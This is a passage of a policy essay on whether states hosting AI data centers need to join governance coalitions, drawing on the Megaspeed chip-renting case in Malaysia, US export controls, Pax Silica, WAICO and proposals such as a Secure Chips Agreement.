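# Data center host states as members of AI coalitions

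## Which states have a hold on AI computing power

Companies train and run advanced AI models on specialized chips, which they install by the thousand in data centers. Governments can count these chips, license their sale and withhold them, which is hard to do with algorithms or talent. Many plans for governing the most capable ("frontier") models therefore start from computing power ("compute"). A few states supply the chips, and a larger and more varied group hosts them. A host state is the state where a data center is located, regardless of who owns or rents the machines.

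Governments that form a coalition to set rules for frontier AI have to decide whether to include host states. The states that supply the chips might not need them, since data centers can't run without those chips. But the suppliers' rules might fail once the chips are running in a country that never agreed to them. The most important member may instead be the home state of the operator, the company that runs the data center or sells cloud services from it.

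### From the factory to the user

Several governments can have a say over the same AI chips, as a case in the Malaysian state of Johor shows. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips there for the Chinese technology firm Alibaba, in a data center of the Malaysian group YTL. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Alice Huang founded in 2023 and that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia designs its chips in California, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan on machines from the Dutch firm ASML.

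US rules stop Alibaba from buying the best AI chips freely, but renting lets it use them over a network without taking delivery. Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records from 2024 and 2025. Its report, published in The Straits Times as *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), puts the total at about $13.3 billion across 110 entries, including loans and overlapping deals. One entry is an $897 million agreement with a YTL company for 96 megawatts of data center capacity over seven years. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, is the recurring customer in the records. Reuters could not establish which deals went through or who used all the equipment, so the records are better evidence of how the parties arranged the business than of how much computing Alibaba got.

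| Point in the chain | Company in the Megaspeed case | State with a hold | What that state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | Write export rules that follow the chip abroad |
| Fabrication | TSMC, using ASML machines | Taiwan, the Netherlands | Limit whom the chipmaker or the machine maker may supply |
| Export | Aivres Systems, a server seller in California | United States | Grant or refuse a license |
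| Installation | YTL, the landlord | Malaysia | Allow or block the building, its power supply and its imports |
| Operation | Speedmatrix and its parent Megaspeed | Malaysia, Singapore | Inspect, demand records, fine, close |
| Use | Alibaba, through Apex | Malaysia, Singapore, China | Decide who may rent and for what purpose |

The United States tried several of these points in turn. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), US officials opened an investigation in 2024 because they suspected Megaspeed was routing chips to China, and in May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records. A month later, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Huang, then its chief executive. Yet the records that Reuters saw include an $804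 million order dated July 2025, from Speedmatrix to Aivres, for 249 computing modules with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Aivres may never have delivered them, but if the date is right, Megaspeed kept seeking Nvidia hardware after Nvidia had refused to sell to it.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department went further and put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Anyone sending them items covered by US export rules now needs a license, and officials will presume that applications should be denied, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred.

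A listing of this kind governs deliveries. It does not remove chips already installed in Johor, where control depends more on who runs the data center than on the export license. Malaysia's investment authority announced that it would advise every data center operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the listed companies, Tan reports. Around the same time, the data center company DayOne told its lenders that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, which had rented 18 megawatts from it, according to ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). So the pressure came from Washington and DayOne acted on it, while the Malaysian government gave advice but did not issue an order. This can be read as proof that the United States gets its way without Malaysia in any coalition, or as a case in which it got its way because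 Malaysia chose to go along.

### Territory and nationality

International law gives states two main grounds for claiming authority over what happens in a data center. The host state has territorial jurisdiction, which is authority over people, property and conduct within its borders. Malaysian law therefore applies to the Johor site, its staff, its electricity and its imports, whatever the nationality of the chips' owner. The operator's home state has nationality jurisdiction, which is authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Singapore could use it to require Megaspeed to identify its customers, or to turn some of them away, at sites abroad as well as in Singapore.

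Subsidiaries make the division less clear. Speedmatrix is legally a Malaysian company, so Malaysia can claim it on both grounds, while Singapore reaches it mainly by giving orders to its parent. The United States relies on a claim that fits neither ground neatly, because its export rules apply to the goods wherever they go. Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* explains that one Nvidia model stayed out of China's reach because Nvidia designed it in California, which made it subject to US controls. Other governments may dispute how far such a claim can extend, but companies that hope to buy more American chips seldom challenge it.

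An operator's home state can be much harder to identify than the host state. In March 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with a firm named Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia, at a likely cost of more than $2.5 billion. Aolani then ran hardware worth roughly $100 million, and Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* adds that it was not clear who was paying for the expansion. Nvidia said the arrangement was lawful as long as the builders complied with export controls, though a US rule of November 2026 later tightened the terms for remote access. Engadget places Aolani in Singapore. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* mentions a Singapore venture-capital firm among its founding investors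 and a holding company in the Cayman Islands. A coalition that wanted to work through Aolani's home state would first have to settle which state that was, and the Cayman Islands have little reason to take an interest in a server hall in Malaysia.

A state can claim authority over a data center without being able to control it. It may write rules for its companies abroad, but it may not send inspectors or police onto another state's territory without that state's consent. Singapore could order Megaspeed to switch off machines in Johor and fine it at home for refusing, but it would need Malaysia's consent to enter the data hall and switch them off itself. Malaysia can enter the hall and cut the power, but its inspectors could not tell from the racks and cables who was using the chips or for what. The customer accounts and logs that would show this may be on the operator's systems in another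 country. The United States can block the next shipment of chips if it learns in time who the buyer is and who is behind the buyer.

Getting accurate information is a large part of the difficulty. The Commerce Department listed one of the seven companies it blacklisted, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia. The Malaysian trade ministry replied that no such entity existed in the country, and Tan identifies it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. The error was small and probably did no harm, but it came after an investigation of about two years, and a Malaysian official with access to the company register could have caught it in an afternoon.

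### When a member is necessary

Everyone in this debate agrees that host states are useful, but whether they are necessary is a stricter question. A state is a necessary member of a coalition if the coalition's aim fails when that state stays out, and if outsiders cannot make up for its absence. Suppose Malaysia stayed out and blacklisted tenants remained in Johor as a result. This would threaten the coalition's aim, but Malaysia would still not be a necessary member if landlords such as DayOne, who worry about their lenders and their supply of chips, then evicted the tenants themselves.

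Which states have a hold on AI computing power also depends on the coalition's aim. A coalition that only wants to keep new chips from certain buyers asks little of a host. Limiting what anyone may train on chips already installed puts much more at stake for the host, because someone has to inspect data centers for years after the chips are sold. A coalition may also need hosts as a group without needing any particular one, if a refusing host's computing work could not easily move to another host that also refuses.

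A coalition can need a host state's cooperation without needing it as a member. The two are easy to confuse because "bringing the hosts in" can mean three different offers.

The most generous form of membership gives a host state a vote on the rules. The host can then help shape the rules it will later have to enforce, but it can also obstruct them. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral group for controls on arms and dual-use exports, decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up a change that all the others want.

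A host state may instead become a member without a vote. It attends meetings, learns what other members know, and shares in any benefits the coalition distributes, but the leading states make the decisions.

Under the third offer, the host gets no seat, and the supplier ships chips only if the host or the operator accepts limits on customers, reporting duties or inspections. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration later withdrew, worked roughly this way. It sorted countries into three tiers for licensing. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore were in the second, and all three objected to a scheme that would keep them at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. The supplier gives up the least under this offer, but the episode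 suggests that conditions can strain relations with hosts, even though all three countries still wanted American chips.

### Two coalitions

All three of those countries have since joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on the supply chains behind AI. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea founded it in Washington on 12 December 2025. *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) describes the founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, as non-binding. The signatories express a wish to reduce excessive dependencies, to build trusted networks that include data centers, and to cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology. The declaration creates no governing body and contains no voting procedure. A host that signs therefore gets membership without a vote. Formally, so does every other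 signatory, but the United States convenes the meetings and controls the licenses.

The declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute. The Atlantic Council says that Qatar and the UAE, both signatories, bring energy and sovereign capital, and that Singapore brings its position as a regional hub for networks and American technology firms. The membership only loosely matches the chain from chip to user. Taiwan, where the chips come from, is a partner but has not signed. Malaysia, where Megaspeed and Aolani put their chips, is not in the member list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (June 2026).

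On 15 November 2026 ten members went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, on the joint protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure. Singapore, Qatar and the UAE signed alongside the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, including one on technology security and resilience, and notes that the text does not specify how the governments will carry out their commitments. The declaration also creates no treaty obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports.

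On 25 June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate "AI Opportunity Statement" at a Pax Silica summit, and press reports sometimes present that number as the coalition's size. The National, for example, reported that Pax Silica had expanded its footprint with 35 signatures. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, gave separate figures in an interview for IANS's *AI security* (2026), counting 24 members at that date and 35 signatories of the statement. Signing the statement is a lighter commitment than membership. Its signatories favor "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research and wider access to compute and data centers, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

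China leads the other coalition. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia among the founders, and TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. WAICO has the firmer legal form of the two coalitions because it is an intergovernmental organization with a founding agreement and a headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aims are international cooperation, global governance, and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Apart from China, the chip suppliers are not members. Its members include some data center host states, such as Indonesia, where ByteDance has reportedly considered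 a cluster of more than 7,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

The United States has considered making states choose between AI coalitions. In August 2026 Reuters described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The letter would tell them that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not mention China by name. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both coalitions. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department meant to send it or whether the wording would change. Exclusion from Pax Silica would have no direct effect on a country, because the declaration is non-binding. A host would fear losing its priority for American chips, but the United States could lower that priority with or without Pax Silica.

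There are three competing views on which states an AI coalition needs. The first is that the chip-supplying states are enough, because every data center depends on them for its next generation of hardware and they can set any conditions they like on the sale. The second is that host states must be members, because only the host government can inspect a data center or shut it down once the chips are inside. The third is that the operator's home state matters more than either, because the company running the machines knows its customers, can cut them off remotely, and answers first to the government where it has its headquarters.

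## The case that chip-supplying states are enough

The case for leaving AI governance to the chip-supplying states starts from how few companies can make advanced AI chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) found that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and not in any of the large new host states in Southeast Asia or the Gulf.

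A host cannot escape this dependence with one large purchase. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation becomes outdated within years or even months, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, want many more democracies to host data centers but concede that a host will still rely on foreign suppliers for the hardware.

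A supplier can therefore attach conditions to every order, and a host that rejects them goes without the next generation of chips. The suppliers also don't have to negotiate terms with dozens of governments. On this view, no host has to be a member, because the suppliers can make up for its absence by cutting off its supply.

The threat works best when the suppliers have other places to put the chips. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast discussion, that many chips barred from one country could not simply go to the West, which was short of data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see a similar limit in American electricity supply. The suppliers may therefore need some host states, but they can still turn down any particular one.

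### How US law follows a chip abroad

The United States has the most developed law for setting such terms. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license for exports, for re-exports from one foreign country to another, and for transfers between parties inside a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control agency, writes and enforces the rules.

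A seller shipping an Nvidia server to Johor, Malaysia, must first classify it. The most powerful data center chips fall into a controlled category, and whether a shipment needs a license then depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a license to be shipped to Malaysia or change hands within it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same applies to Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report the transaction.

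The chip in that server probably came from a factory in Taiwan, so it may never have been in the United States. US law still applies to it through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also covers items made in a plant if a "major component" of the plant is a product of such technology. BIS counts any equipment essential to production as a major component, including testing equipment. Advanced chip factories depend on American tools, so the rule can cover the chips they make.

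The rule has several versions, which BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists in a table. Each combines a type of American input with a type of product and a list of destinations or users. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how they expanded. In 2020 BIS used the rule against anyone making chips for Huawei with American technology, and in 2024 it extended the rule to more chips and chipmaking machines, which brought South Korean firms operating in China under it. The version for advanced computing chips now applies regardless of destination. But an item can fall under US law without needing a license. BIS (2022) clarified that the license requirement still depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use.

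US export controls still apply to chips after delivery. If Speedmatrix, the Malaysian operator in the Megaspeed case, sold its servers to a firm in Jakarta (a re-export) or to a neighboring firm in Johor (an in-country transfer), the sale could need a US license even if no American were involved. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, officials also presume they should refuse a license to a company whose headquarters or parent is in China, even if the company itself is in another country.

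BIS can also approve an operator in advance as a "validated end user", which lets it receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND said on ChinaTalk that data center operators with this status must account for their chips twice a year, meet standards for physical and computer security, and accept on-site inspections. A host government could refuse to let American inspectors in, but its companies would then risk losing the approval and the chips that come with it.

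The law has weak points. An exporter's liability depends on what it knew about the end use, which gives it a reason not to ask, although BIS guidance requires companies to follow up on warning signs. For years the law also covered delivering chips but not renting out access to them. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was outside its rules, and it narrowed that position only in November 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

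### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to govern hosts through chip sales was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, also known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It set its limits in total processing performance, a measure of computing power. The table converts these limits to H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, using the approximate conversions Heim gave on ChinaTalk.

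| Destination | Route to the chips | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 partners | No license needed | None |
| Most other countries | Exception for small orders | About 1,700 H100-equivalents |
| Most other countries | Ordinary license | About 50,000 H100-equivalents for the whole country |
| Most other countries | Validated end user | Separate, higher allocations with security conditions |
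| Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | License, with a presumption of denial | In effect, no chips |

The country cap was about half the size of the 100,000-chip cluster that Elon Musk had recently announced. A middle-tier country that wanted more chips had to rely on validated operators, and the rule favored companies from the top tier. Microsoft could build throughout the middle tier with a single authorization, while G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, would have needed a new one for each country. American companies had to keep most of their AI computing power in the United States, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security. Middle-tier companies could earn larger allocations by meeting security standards and giving up Chinese technology.

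The caps never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The rule remained in the regulations, and in May 2026 GAO found that the non-enforcement policy was also a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. On 19 November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained AI model. But BIS kept one important part, the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which the *AI Diffusion Rule* had rewritten.

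The episode shows that the United States could draft terms for most of the world without any host's signature, and that a new administration could drop them within four months. If a coalition relies on one supplier's law, its rules can change whenever that government does. The episode leaves open whether country caps would have worked.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a more durable arrangement, a treaty among the suppliers called the Secure Chips Agreement. Belfield models it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states outside the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under Belfield's treaty, a new International AI Agency would write safeguards for frontier AI and monitor compliance. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large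 quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant.

Only a small group has to participate actively in the agreement, because the companies that matter are in the five supplier states. Other states could join by verifiably committing to the safeguards, and they could buy chips in bulk once the agency found them compliant. Each member would also regulate frontier training at home and track the advanced chips on its territory.

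The suppliers would track chips in stages. They would first give each chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A chain of custody would then make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and auditors would carry out random checks from the factories to the data centers. Later chips might carry hardware that confirms their location, or that disables them unless another party keeps renewing permission.

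In the last stage, and not before, members would withhold chips from states that stayed out. Belfield's main worry is a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated. Members would have their own reasons to cut off such a country, since it would expose them to unsafe systems and undercut their companies. They could resume sales if it complied. Withholding these chips would have little effect on ordinary trade, because they are about one in 400,000 of all chips made.

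Refusing to sell chips takes only five governments, but the safeguards also require someone to review training runs and audit data centers in every compliant state. The host's own officials would do much of that work. Belfield's scheme therefore makes hosts members with duties, using chips as the inducement. A defender of the supplier view can reply that these hosts would be accepting rules written by others. That is a good reply for a host that wants more chips, but it is less convincing for one that already has a large stock installed.

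Cutting off supply also takes time to work, and its effect is partial. Egan reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a country without new supplies could train the same model with an eighth of the chips after two years. It would still fall behind the newest systems, which is the result Belfield wants, but it could keep producing models as capable as those at the frontier when the suppliers cut it off. Belfield also accepts that the scheme would be much less attractive if AI progress stopped depending so heavily on computing power.

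### Diversion after sale

Buyers can pass chips on to people who should not have them. Egan cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Journalists traced one shipment worth almost twice the $57 million that BIS spent on enforcement in a year. Belfield, writing in September 2024, called diversion relatively small. That view is hard to maintain if the later estimate is anywhere near right, since 140,000 chips would more than fill the cluster Musk had announced.

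In the largest leak that Egan describes, Huawei used a shell company to obtain more than 2.9 million advanced chips from TSMC in Taiwan. The chips leaked at the factory, so bringing host states into a coalition would not have prevented it. The leak is evidence that supplier states police their own companies badly, which they would need to fix under any of the three views.

Belfield argues that random audits would probably catch smugglers diverting chips to a data center fit for frontier training, because it would need so many. A proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, would go further by making companies verify that advanced chips remain in authorized places. One method is to send a chip a coded challenge and time its response, which takes slightly longer if the chip has been moved far away. Nvidia has objected to back doors and remote "kill switches", but the Center for AI Safety Action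 Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, responds in *The Chip Security Act* that the text forbids both.

Location checks fit the view that supplier states are enough, because chip companies can build them in before the chips leave the factory. But they may reduce sales. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that visible enforcement features on American chips leave room for competitors, and notes that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. The checks also don't control who rents the chips, since a chip confirmed to be in Johor passes no matter who is using it.

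### Resentment among partners

Governments that had considered themselves close to Washington reacted badly to the Diffusion Rule. Egan reports that Poland's deputy prime minister called it "incomprehensible", that Israel convened an emergency panel after being placed outside the top tier, and that the European Commission objected. Belfield expects the Secure Chips Agreement to face a long-standing criticism of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides the world into states that may have a technology and states that may not.

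How much this matters depends on which state is resentful. Poland makes no advanced AI chips and can do little to disrupt their supply. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and its parliament has approved motions for a national cloud under Dutch control to reduce dependence on American companies. Egan stresses that US export controls depend on allied compliance. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington a claim over ASML's and TSMC's products, but it would be much harder to enforce if the Dutch or Taiwanese government objected. The United States has often preferred to bargain. It negotiated common terms for chipmaking machines with Japan and the Netherlands, and when it widened its rules in December 2024 it offered some countries exemptions and incentives, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. A coalition of suppliers could therefore break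 up from inside, even if the hosts are weak.

So far, hosts have resented US chip controls but not refused to accept them. India, Singapore and the UAE objected to the Diffusion Rule and later joined Pax Silica. The November 2026 license requirement then applied to Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, and to Brazil and Indonesia, which had signed up to China's WAICO. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore's first response was to review the measure. This supports the view that chip-supplying states are enough, since Washington imposed its terms on members and non-members alike. But it also gives hosts reason to question the value of membership, and a disappointed host might do only what the license requires.

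US chip export policy toward China makes Washington's requests to host states harder to justify. In August 2025 the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS moved the more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for Chinese buyers, subject to conditions. A Malaysian minister might reasonably ask why local data centers should turn away Chinese customers while American officials consider applications to sell chips to China directly.

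### Chinese chips as a substitute

The suppliers' leverage would shrink if hosts could buy comparable chips from China, whose best-known AI chips are Huawei's Ascend series. Few are available now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's AI chip production at 1 to 4 percent of US production in 2025 and expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026.

A deal that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even if China's production equaled 2 percent of US production, China could match that quantity only if the United States produced 25 million comparable chips a year and China exported every chip it made. China's AI companies are already short of computing power, which is why some of them rent it in Malaysia, and exporting chips would leave them with less.

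These estimates are imprecise, and the upper figure for 2025 is four times the lower one. Both years' figures are ratios, so China's share could fall while its output rose, if American output rose faster. They also measure production, and no comparable estimate of China's exports seems to be public. Beijing might send scarce chips abroad for political reasons, and a few thousand could be enough for a small host that wants them for government services. Each American H200 that a Chinese company buys could also free a Chinese-made chip for export.

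The United States has tried to extend its law to Chinese substitutes as well. In May 2025 BIS concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that new BIS guidance said using the chips anywhere in the world would break those controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes the guidance more mildly, saying that users risk a violation, with penalties that include fines, prison and the loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges is probably the most serious threat to a company in Kuala Lumpur or Abu Dhabi, because it would end the company's supply of American chips. The threat would be much weaker for a host that had decided to rely on Chinese chips.

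Belfield thought in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away, and Egan found a year later that China had yet to show it could make competitive AI chips at scale. Many of Huawei's best chips had come from TSMC. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues count more than $150 billion in Chinese support for the industry since 2014, with up to $47.5 billion more announced in 2024. If that support eventually enables China to make enough good chips to export, the current suppliers will probably lose leverage first over hosts that need few chips and already have close ties to Beijing.

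## The case that host states must be members

The case for bringing host states into a coalition has three premises. First, a supplier that withholds chips controls only future shipments, because installed chips keep working without a new license. Second, only the host government can lawfully enter the data center, inspect or seize the machines, or cut their power. Third, customers who dislike one country's rules can rent chips in another, so one large host that stays out could undo what the other members do. If all three are true, a coalition that wants to govern how people use AI chips will fail without the hosts.

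Few authors make the whole argument, but several make parts of it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can more easily regulate and inspect a company that has sunk capital into its territory than one that serves it from another continent. Heim, Fist and colleagues warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that if one country imposes oversight alone, cloud companies and their customers may shift to countries with weaker rules, and that high-risk projects will go there too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a similar effect for restrictions on AI models. If users have no supervised alternative, demand moves from channels that auditors can partly check to offshore providers and illicit supply chains.

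Companies replace chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so a host state that loses its supply still has usable chips for some time. Training also becomes more efficient, as Egan found, so even a stock of chips that never grows can train better models over time. A limit on what anyone may train therefore has to cover old chips as well as new ones.

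If suppliers could turn chips off remotely, they would need neither the host's police nor its permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that chip-importing states would resist this, because it would give a few chip-producing states control over critical infrastructure. It also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI governance, works with the consent of its members and cannot disable a nuclear plant remotely.

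Outsiders can also stop a data center by force. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. But a coalition could not run an inspection program by force.

### The weakest link

The claim that one unwilling host can undo everyone else's work comes from the economics of public goods. A public good is something that everyone can enjoy once it exists and that one person's use does not diminish, such as a stable climate. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of what each member of a group contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If three members contribute x₁, x₂ and x₃, the total X can take three forms:

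- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂ and x₃
- Best shot: X = the largest of x₁, x₂ and x₃

The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to relations between states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gases depends on summation, because it makes no difference where the cuts happen. Inventing a vaccine is a best-shot good, because one country's success is enough for all. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because the effort fails if the disease survives in even one country.

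Suppose that hosts A, B and C each have 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that a coalition wants a safety review before any training run that uses 50,000 of them for three months. A and B each catch 90 percent of the developers who try to skip the review, while C catches 10 percent. Developers who want to avoid the review will rent in C, so the coalition catches only 10 percent of them, even though the average rate across the three hosts is about 63 percent. That result would stay the same even if A spent heavily and caught everyone, but it would rise to 50 percent if C caught 50 percent. A trained model is a file, so a developer who evades the review in C can then use the model in A and B as well.

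C's size matters, however. If C had only 2,000 H100-equivalents, the same run would take more than six years there, and few developers would wait that long. The coalition would catch 90 percent whether or not C joined. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, makes a similar point about the climate, where Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make much difference. The weakest-link argument therefore gives a coalition reason to recruit hosts that could accommodate a forbidden run, but not every country with a server hall.

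The argument that host states must be members fits some aims better than others. It fits a ban on dangerous training runs, because one successful violation could cause the harm. Keeping Chinese companies short of computing power is closer to a summation good, where each contribution adds to the total. Each cluster that Alibaba rents in Johor weakens that policy roughly in proportion to the cluster's size, but does not defeat it. Safety research is closer to a best-shot good, since a method that one country discovers can be used in all of them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) discusses the possibility that a "privileged group" of states has enough resources and enough to gain to provide such a good whatever others do. A coalition with that kind of aim could manage without most host states.

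Hirshleifer found that groups come closer to providing enough of a good when the smallest contribution sets the supply (a weakest-link good) than when contributions add up. A member that does too little reduces its own benefit, so it has less reason to leave the work to others. In Barrett's account of smallpox, for example, once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong incentive to eliminate it too, because it could then stop paying for vaccination.

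The last data center host outside a coalition can have an incentive to stay out, because it can attract and earn money from every customer who wants to avoid the rules. Barrett describes this effect for pollution and calls it leakage. When some countries cut their emissions, their industries' costs rise and polluting production shifts to countries that did not. Heim and colleagues share Belfield's worry about compute havens, which they compare to Ireland's use of low corporate taxes to attract companies. A coalition therefore cannot count on the last large host to join out of self-interest, and would have to offer it something or threaten it.

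### What operators can do, and what they need from the host

Heim and colleagues propose that governments regulate AI developers through the companies that provide their computing power, as they already use banks to detect money laundering. A provider could take on four roles. Their case study is the United States, so the last column of the table applies their scheme to a host such as Malaysia.

| Role | What the operator does | Feasibility in 2024 | Power the host would have to use |
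|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, hardware and networks so that nobody steals a model | Good against opportunistic attackers, not against well-resourced ones | Set security standards and inspect sites |
| Record keeper | Keeps data on customers and their use of chips | High | Require operators to keep records and disclose them |
| Verifier | Checks who the customer is, what kind of job is running and how much computing power it uses | Likely for large jobs, but not for details of code and data | Require identity checks and audit the operator |
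| Enforcer | Limits or ends a customer's access | High for whole accounts, not yet possible for particular models | Order a suspension and punish refusal |

Suppose a customer of a data center in Johor, Malaysia, says that it is training several small models, each below the size that requires a safety review. The operator can tell from the billing and hardware data it already collects, without reading the customer's code, that the customer is actually running one large job. It reports the discrepancy to the regulator, which would normally be Malaysian because the data center is in Malaysia. The regulator asks for an explanation and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, orders the operator to suspend the account.

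A host does not acquire these powers just by having a data center on its soil. Even the United States lacked some of them when Heim and colleagues wrote. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, called for cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. But no law explicitly let the government make a cloud company stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. A host that joined a coalition without passing legislation would add little to it.

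Host law can also stop a data center operator from giving information to a foreign regulator. The European Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data from the European Union to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. The information that a regulator needs about AI training mostly concerns companies, which privacy law protects less than individuals, but the rulings show that an operator may be unable to obey both governments. Heim and colleagues suggest that, among close allies, a cloud company could report to the government of the customer's home country, which would share some information with Washington. That would not work for a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because the report would go to Beijing. The Malaysian government would be a more useful recipient.

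The scheme only partly supports the view that host states must be members. Heim and colleagues direct their rules at the companies that own and run data centers, and explicitly prioritize these legal entities over physical locations. An operator's home government might be able to impose all four roles on its own companies abroad, which would leave the host state with less to do.

### A bloc of hosts

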